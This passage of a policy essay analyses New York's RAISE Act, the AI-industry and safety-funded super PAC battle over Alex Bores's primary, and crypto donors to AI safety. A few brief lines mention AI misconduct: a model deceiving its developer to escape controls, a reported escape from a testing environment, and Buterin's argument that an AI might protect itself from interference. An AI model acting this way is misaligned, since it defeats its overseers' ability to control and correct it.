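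Before releasing such a model, a developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, install appropriate safeguards, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by the model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek fines and a court order forcing a developer to comply. New York's legislators had passed the ban on dangerous releases that Newsom had vetoed in California less than nine months earlier.

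### What Hochul changed

Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill until 19 December. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, which gave her a strong position in negotiations. She signed the June text, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Those changes are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the June text and replaces it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

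| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
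| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have caused death or injury |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, through fines and court orders | Attorney general, through fines, and a new state office |

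The largest loss in the amendments was the ban on dangerous releases. Developers must still publish and follow a safety framework, but they decide how much risk it allows. The amended act no longer mentions court orders, though it does not change the attorney general's powers under other laws.

The narrower definition of an incident may matter almost as much. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the June text would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours, provided the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act counts a theft only once it has led to death or injury, when a warning is least useful. It does require early warning in one case: developers must report a model that deceives them in order to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher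 risk of catastrophe.

The change in scope had mixed effects. The June text applied to a company that had spent $100 million on computing, even if it had no customers. Such a company now does not have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passes $500 million, which helps a kind of startup that a16z likes to back. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, raised $1 billion from investors including a16z in 2024 without a product to sell. But the amended act has no minimum training cost, so it will reach smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the attorney general can fine only the large developers.

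Hochul's version also contains duties that the June text lacked. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. To operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of the office that enforces the act. Developers can file the statement without an official approving the model, though the requirement looks a little like licensing.

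The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which since 2015 has required many crypto companies to hold a special licence, the BitLicense, to do business in New York. In *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused the same department of pressuring banks and insurers. Crypto veterans who distrust official discretion therefore have better reason to worry about the RAISE Act than about SB 53, particularly since the office can add reporting requirements. But it has to do so by writing rules, which is what Coinbase wanted from the SEC, and nothing in the act lets it delay a release.

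### Who asked for the changes

Ha reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied her. The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition led by a16z and Y Combinator, was one of the groups working against AI regulation in the state. Transformer reported in August 2025 that the network planned to invest "north of six figures" in New York. It isn't known how much the network spent or whether it got any clause changed.

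a16z's main argument was familiar from California. Anjney Midha, the partner who had opened the firm's campaign against SB 1047, wrote on X in June that the RAISE Act would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. The coalition also claimed to speak for small companies. The June text answered most of that complaint with its $100 million threshold, and the startups it did cover were exceptionally well funded.

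Other companies cared more about having to follow different rules in different states. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the final deal because aligning with California would reduce "patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). This suggests that part of the industry would tolerate a mild AI safety law if other states had the same one.

Bores described the lobbying differently, telling Fortune that 55 organisations had supported the bill and that the opposition was always "a small subset of Silicon Valley" that wanted no rules for AI at all (Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). That description is unfair to Tech:NYC. Leading the Future denies that it opposes all regulation and says it wants a national framework.

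Hochul's own reason, given in her approval message, was that the bill would put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Crypto companies had made much the same complaint about the SEC, and a16z about SB 1047. Her complaint fits the ban on releases, since nobody could be sure which risks a court would find unreasonable. The amended act is also more specific in listing ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. But vagueness can't explain why the limit on fines fell from $10 million to $1 million, since both limits are equally specific.

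Hochul's wish to match California explains the fines better than a wish to please the industry does. SB 53 has the same $1 million limit, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that Bores and Gounardes accepted lower fines to bring the two laws closer together. Hochul also kept or added requirements that go beyond California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York but ordinarily have 15 days in California, and SB 53 has nothing like New York's ownership filings. A governor who only wanted to please the industry would have had no reason to include these requirements. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that she also signed the bill eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

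Yet by matching California, Hochul also gave the industry part of what it wanted. SB 53 is mild because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as a16z, OpenAI and many others had urged him to do. Because Hochul borrowed California's text, the campaign against SB 1047 probably did more to weaken New York's law than anything the American Innovators Network did in Albany.

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill. Bores was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was vacating. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively chooses its representative. The New Republic reports that Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, thought the super PAC wanted to show every member of Congress that regulating AI would lead to "complete political destruction".

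The advertisements mostly left out the RAISE Act, which 84% of New Yorkers had supported in a June 2025 poll. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the government enforce immigration law. The attack suited a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but it was odd coming from this super PAC, whose donors included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Bores answered that he had quit after Palantir signed a deal to help the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement, according to Fortune (2026).

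Fairshake had used the same method, attacking candidates' honesty without mentioning crypto, and one of the same people was in charge. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, signed the federal filing in which Think Big (2026), Leading the Future's Democratic arm, reported its latest spending against Bores. Think Big also supported two New York congressmen, Joe Morelle and Ritchie Torres, in primaries that weren't very competitive, much as Fairshake had backed safe incumbents.

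Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the race would help decide whether the American people got any say in how AI develops. But his opponents could point to the money spent on his behalf. In a televised debate, his main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, said that Bores wasn't telling voters about his support from Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire". Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, claimed that the regulation Bores proposed would be a dream come true for technology companies. Bores answered, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?"

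### The money for and against him

Groups supporting Bores spent more than Leading the Future spent against him. The Intercept's figure of $21.3 million combines Leading the Future's and Public First's spending on the race. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* divides the sum into roughly $8 million against Bores and $13 million for him.

The Intercept's figure also leaves out groups outside those two networks. The largest of them on Bores's side was You Can Push Back, created by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Larsen gave all but $1,500 of the $3.5 million it had raised by the end of May. Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's main donors, so crypto money supported Bores too. Another group, Dream NYC, got most of its early money from an Anthropic employee, according to City & State's *A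 cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026).

*Micah takes Manhattan* (City & State, 2026) puts the total spent for Bores, including by these groups, at about $18 million, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts it at $19 million. Leading the Future claimed the total was $21 million, from five "dark-money" super PACs. It may have counted the roughly $3 million that Nuestro PAC, a Latino political group, spent against Lasher. "Dark money" usually means money from hidden donors, so the label doesn't fit Larsen's group.

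Leading the Future's network spent first in this race, although Leading the Future also said that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war. By 19 February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was just putting in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, makes a broader, more plausible version of the claim. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and that without that support none of this would necessarily have happened. If he is right, the AI campaign took its method from Fairshake but not its motive.

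AI company employees did not all side with their leaders. By early June, Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $186,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. OpenAI employees had given it $57,500, even though the company's president, Greg Brockman, was paying for the attacks on Bores.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss, put $10 million into a super PAC that supported Lasher. In all, outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, which Gioino says made it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

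### Why Bores lost

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came third with 11%, followed by the public health expert Nina Schwalbe with 7% and George Conway, a prominent critic of Trump, with 6%.

The $8 million of attacks could have decided a race with a four-point gap, especially a primary. But Bores also had $18 million or more in support, and nobody knows how he would have done if neither side had spent anything. He might have been one of several little-known candidates. In March a poll for Public First had put him at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher and two ahead of Schlossberg (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Public First had an interest in that result, but the poll suggests that Bores gained a lot of support while the attacks were running.

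Lasher's advantages would explain his win without any help from the AI industry. Nadler had chosen him as his successor, Hochul and Bloomberg had endorsed him, and Rogelberg writes that he was expected to win. He also had stronger local roots. City & State (2026) reported that Bores led the field in fundraising at the start of the year, but that Lasher got a larger share of his donations from the district than any other candidate did. Some voters may have disliked Bores's past at Palantir without seeing any advertisements about it.

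### A warning or a mistake

The result was one of Leading the Future's first wins in a competitive race. It may have succeeded as a warning even if the advertisements changed few votes, because politicians saw a state legislator pass an AI safety bill, face months of attacks and lose. Bores told his supporters that night that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted to make an example of him.

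However, the winner, Lasher, was a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. His name came second on the Assembly bill, after Bores's, and after his victory he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. He told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Before the vote, Public First's Democratic arm had argued that a contest between the act's author and a co-sponsor proved that Leading the Future's plan had backfired. If the super PAC spent its $8 million to have one fewer vote for AI regulation in Congress, it did not succeed.

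Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future had a narrower aim, which was to warn politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. If so, Lasher's win doesn't weaken the warning, because he had only put his name to somebody else's bill. An ambitious legislator could conclude that voting for AI rules is safe but writing them is dangerous. That would still help the industry, since a bill needs someone willing to spend months working on it.

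Public First also failed to achieve its goal, despite having the larger budget. Kovacevich says it hoped to show that it could elect a vocal champion of AI regulation. Still, its spending showed future sponsors that they wouldn't have to face the industry's money alone. Katie Porter had no comparable help when Fairshake attacked her in 2024.

The campaign was only partly responsible for turning AI regulation into an election issue. Sledge suggests that the story of AI money in the midterms may come down to this one primary, which led the industry to keep a lower profile. But anger about data centres and jobs was also growing, and could have driven the super PACs away from contested races even without Bores. Most voters did not base their choice on AI. In July Axios found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on the issue alone. The research firm Blue Rose had found that AI was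 gaining importance among voters faster than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th out of 39.

In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gioino compares this with gun control, where most Americans have wanted stricter laws for decades but Congress has rarely acted. A super PAC can succeed against a large majority if few people in that majority base their vote on the issue.

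### Bills since the primary

The bills that followed don't suggest that Bores's defeat frightened Congress. A month later, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent verification of the largest developers, a requirement the RAISE Act's sponsors had dropped before their bill passed. By September, Republican leaders in the Senate were discussing whether to let the federal government block unsafe models. Still, the House sponsors had published their draft before the primary, and they were offering the industry preemption in return, which Bores had not offered. Anthropic's Mythos and the escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment also gave Congress urgent reasons to act, which outweighed any warning from a primary in Manhattan.

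Bores has become easier for politicians to approach. In September he launched Who Decides, a non-profit that aims to help Democrats agree on an AI agenda and will work through existing groups in 11 battleground states. It had raised $10 million and was seeking another $20 million in 2027. He told Fortune that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI. All of them were Democrats. These are Bores's own counts, and the second probably reflects Coxon's resignation more than the election, but politicians who feared any association with him would presumably have kept away.

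Legislators who did heed the warning are harder to find, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Most state legislatures had also finished their regular sessions before Bores lost, so 2027 will be the first year when most state legislators decide whether to sponsor an AI safety bill knowing what happened to him.

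## Crypto money and libertarians in favour of AI safety rules

Chris Larsen, whose group spent millions backing Alex Bores, is one of several people who have used crypto fortunes to support AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype with large crypto holdings, funded it years earlier. Some libertarians and conservatives also want rules for AI developers, though they disagree about which ones.

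### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried took up effective altruism as a student, after meeting the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, to reduce dangers to humanity's long-term future, including AI and pandemics. By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

He was also one of crypto's most active lobbyists and wanted Congress to give the CFTC more authority over crypto. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher from the AI safety community who had worked on AI policy, in a Democratic House primary in Oregon. Flynn lost. The campaign predated Fairshake and was one of the first big crypto-funded campaigns in a congressional primary.

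The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' money, and he received a 25-year sentence. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, reports recommending $753,162 to help people who had lost Future Fund grants change careers.

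Bankman-Fried's companies had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

### FTX as an argument against AI safety

FTX's collapse gave opponents of AI regulation an easy line of attack. In December 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer very critical of AI safety groups, published an article saying that effective altruism had funded the field "with half a billion dollars" and naming Bankman-Fried among the main donors. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, was especially vulnerable to this criticism because FTX's bankruptcy estate had sought records of $6.5 million that the center received in 2022.

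Some of the criticism is fair, because people who claimed to be good at judging risk misjudged one of their largest donors. MacAskill had vouched for Bankman-Fried and, according to Fortune (2022), had tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter with him. After the collapse, MacAskill rejected suggestions that effective altruism was partly to blame. But TIME reported in 2023 that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before.

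Bankman-Fried's funding of AI safety work is a poor argument against an AI safety bill. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on who paid the researcher who tested it. Crypto companies are also badly placed to make the argument, since Bankman-Fried committed his fraud at a crypto exchange, FTX. Paradigm, the investment firm that filed a brief supporting Coinbase, had invested $278 million in FTX. The crypto industry asked Congress not to judge it by one man, and AI safety groups can reasonably ask the same.

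In a more serious version of the charge, critics say Bankman-Fried took reckless gambles because he thought the expected good justified them, and that people who reason this way about AI might support extreme policies. That is a reason to look closely at a proposal to ban AI research, but it has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety plan, which anyone with ordinary caution could support.

### Buterin's gift

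Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, which later backed SB 1047, was larger than everything the Future Fund had committed. It came from a huge number of tokens that the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him in 2021 without asking, so they could use his name in their marketing (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*). The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin sold some of them and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He divided the rest between the institute and a Covid relief fund for India.

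The quoted price of one token is a poor guide to what trillions of them would sell for, because a large sale drives the price down. Fortune (2021) valued the Indian gift at more than $1 billion but noted that its value would depend on later prices. Buterin expected the institute to get only $10 million to $25 million for its half.

The Future of Life Institute got far more. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page of its tax filings, shows contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, compared with less than $0.5 million in 2020. The page doesn't name the donor, but Buterin's gift must account for nearly all of the increase. The institute then lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. If those losses were on the donated tokens, it realised about $457 million, which is close to Buterin's estimate of roughly $500 million.

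The filings also show expenses of $379 million in 2022, more than twenty times the figure for the year before or the year after. The institute probably moved most of this money to related organisations rather than spending it on AI safety that year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, $45.2 million of its 2025 income, or about 99%, came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute spent $46.2 million that year, up from $17.4 million in 2024, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications.

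Buterin now objects to some of what his money pays for. Malwa reports that in March 2026 he complained publicly that the Future of Life Institute had turned to cultural and political campaigning. He said the institute thinks advanced AI is coming so quickly that it has to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. The institute's *Finances* describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no role in its decisions.

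Buterin's main objection is to relying on safeguards inside AI models and the machines that make DNA. He argues that people can get round these safeguards, so a movement that depends on them will eventually want to ban open-source AI and then help one supposedly good company dominate the world. He also thinks governments will exempt their own security agencies, which may be a source of the danger. The first argument is about where this approach could lead, not the institute's stated policy, and Buterin praised the institute's recent work on preventing AI from concentrating power. He is still a crypto founder who worries about human extinction but distrusts the campaign for AI regulation that he accidentally financed.

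### Tallinn's grants

Tallinn has kept much closer control of his money. He has been on the Future of Life Institute's board since it was founded, and he gives through regular grants. He made his first fortune at Skype, but he has sometimes paid for AI safety work directly in crypto. Fortune (2020) reports that he gave the London company Faculty AI 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins, worth about $316,000, in March 2020. His investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty.

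In 2020 Tallinn made a five-year pledge tied to the price of ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain. For 2024 he owed $42 million, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100). A crash in ether's price would therefore have reduced what he had promised to give, though the formula doesn't show how much of his wealth is in crypto. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that his donations funded $51 million in grants. He also pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main channel for grants.

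Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic, so critics can ask whether his grants help his investments, much as they asked about David Sacks. But in 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The pause would have applied to Anthropic too.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin set out his position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Marc Andreessen published his manifesto. He thanked Tallinn and Sriram Krishnan, the a16z partner who later advised Trump on AI, for comments on the essay. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has made life far better and that delaying it by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he doesn't think markets alone will produce the right technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

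Buterin also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes humans. Gathering resources and protecting itself from interference might help an AI reach almost any goal, and people would be in its way. He calls this argument speculative, but thinks it has withstood enough scrutiny to justify some worry.

Buterin's other fear, which is more recognisably libertarian, is that AI could let a handful of people control a country indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, but AI could watch the population and robots could do the fighting. In online polls, he asked whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed for ten years. They overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever of three possible monopolists he named. The respondents aren't a representative sample of any group, but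 they probably include many crypto supporters.

He calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He thinks people should first build things that make defence easier than attack and don't require trust in a central authority, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. His examples include open-source vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software, and systems that let users add corrections to misleading posts. Good defences protect freedom as well as lives, he argues, because where attack is easy, people end up ruled by whoever is strong enough to protect them.

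Buterin shares effective accelerationism's enthusiasm for technology, but he thinks it neglects defence. He argues that spreading powerful AI widely might stop one group from ruling everyone but would leave a constant danger of catastrophe. He also wants people to keep control over their future, which the purest accelerationists don't consider essential. Unchained quotes him complaining that accelerationists and their opponents both want to give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely.

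### The limits Buterin would accept

AI safety researchers replied that there might be no time to build these defences if superintelligence was only a few years away. Buterin took this seriously in *Vitalik's new article* (2025), a translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later". His first proposal was legal liability, starting with users because they decide what an AI does. This is close to a16z's policy of regulating use. He feared that placing liability further from the user would encourage companies to restrict people secretly, as banks do when they refuse customers.

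But a user who causes a catastrophe may be anonymous or unable to pay, so Buterin would also consider liability for the companies that build models or offer them to the public. He suggested making computer owners liable too if an AI hacked their machines and used them to cause a disaster, which would give owners a reason to improve their security.

He was less keen on SB 1047, though not for a16z's reasons. He thought the $100 million threshold protected most open models, but he objected that training cost is an unreliable measure of danger, citing DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost only $6 million to train. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their armed forces from such laws, even though he considers armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

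If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would support "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", as Bitcoinist quotes him. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The approval would cover every chip or none, so officials couldn't shut down a rival's chips while leaving an ally's running. In an emergency, the world could cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Ordinary laptops would be unaffected.

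Buterin's proposed pause is far more drastic than SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act, and it conflicts with his distrust of central power. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. The rule that all chips must stop together prevents favouritism, but a body could still use the threat of a shutdown as blackmail. Buterin regards both liability and the pause as ways to gain time, because a laptop may eventually be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

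### Other libertarians and conservatives

Libertarian economists often like liability rules because they don't require developers to get an official's permission. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that an AI will suddenly escape human control. Yet in "Foom Liability" (2023) he proposed that developers carry insurance and pay extra damages when an accident has features of such an escape. If such escapes are as unlikely as he thinks, the rule would cost developers little.

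In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil addressed the harder problem of disasters after which nobody could sue. He proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers would pay for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened. This is a good answer to the claim that liability always comes too late, but it works only if smaller accidents happen first, and courts would have to estimate how close each one came to disaster.

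Dean Ball, who later helped draft Trump's AI action plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported some other AI safety rules. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears an AI takeover, argued in TIME that developers should disclose more about their models' abilities and risks and that the law should protect whistleblowers. Ball then proposed that private bodies certify developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in return. Matt Perault of a16z loosely calls this kind of scheme licensing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who campaigns against restrictions on shipping and usually distrusts regulation, supported SB 1047. So did Elon Musk, though his company xAI has since sued to overturn several state AI laws.

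Preemption divides the same groups. Governor Ron DeSantis, a defender of state powers, called it a subsidy to large technology companies. Libertarians who support preemption answer that the Constitution was also meant to create a free national market. Appealing to limited government can't settle the matter, since one side wants to limit the states and the other wants to limit Congress.

Some conservatives fear AI companies more than they fear regulators. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation before deploying them. A month later the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and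 the public strongly supported it. Enforcing such a ban would require a powerful government, so its supporters are hardly libertarian on this issue. Even so, they share a16z's fear that a few companies will control AI. The firm expects regulation to give those companies control, whereas Hawley and Bannon think they will gain it unless the government intervenes.

### Is the industry's spending "dwarfed"?

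Collin McCune of a16z claims that ten years of safety funding have "dwarfed" the industry's political money. Known sums allow a rough test of that claim, and the table separates the main sums by what they paid for. The first two figures come from Longterm Wiki and are rough. The Future of Life Institute's total comes from its tax filings and audited accounts, and excludes 2022 to avoid counting money that it probably only moved elsewhere.

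| Use | Who paid or spent it | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for AI safety | Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | $336 million | Since 2014 |
| Grants, mostly for AI safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Tallinn's money | $141 million | Since 2019 |
| Grants for all causes | FTX Future Fund | About $160 million committed, not all paid | 2022 |
| Grants, staff and campaigning | Future of Life Institute | $107 million | 2014–2025, without 2022 |
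| Advocacy outside elections | Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million | 2026 cycle |
| Federal lobbying on all subjects | OpenAI | $2 million | 2023–2024 |
| Donations to a super PAC | Leading the Future's listed donors | $75 million to $125 million | 2026 cycle |
| Election spending | Groups for stronger AI rules | $44.4 million | 2026 cycle |
| Election spending | Leading the Future and its allies | $27.9 million | 2026 cycle |
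| Election spending | Crypto groups | About $303 million | 2024 and 2026 cycles |

These sums can't be added together, because some are for several causes and one funder's grant may also be counted in another organisation's spending. But Longterm Wiki says Open Philanthropy's $336 million is about 60% of outside funding for AI safety, which implies a total of roughly $560 million. That is at least four times the donations listed for Leading the Future, so McCune was probably right if he meant all safety funding over a decade.

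But McCune was comparing different things. Much of the safety money paid for research, such as experiments on whether models deceive their users. If such research counts as political spending, so should AI companies' research on the safety of their own products. McCune has a point about think tanks, though. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. Such grants can influence legislation without counting as lobbying, and the known totals don't separate them from laboratory research.

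His claim is wrong about election money. Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent about 1.6 times as much as Leading the Future and its allies in the 2026 elections, a clear lead but not nearly enough to dwarf them. Gaps in the federal reports prevent a reliable comparison of lobbying spending.

The sums also suggest that crypto does not uniformly oppose AI safety. The Future of Life Institute appears to have realised roughly $457 million from Buterin's tokens, which is more than crypto groups spent on the 2024 and 2026 elections combined. Most of that election money was meant to help crypto rather than to fight AI rules.

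McCune doesn't think donations alone created the demand for regulation. In the interview where he made the claim, he said the debate sped up in autumn 2023, after heads of AI companies "spooked Capitol Hill" by telling senators that their technology was dangerous and that they wanted to be regulated.
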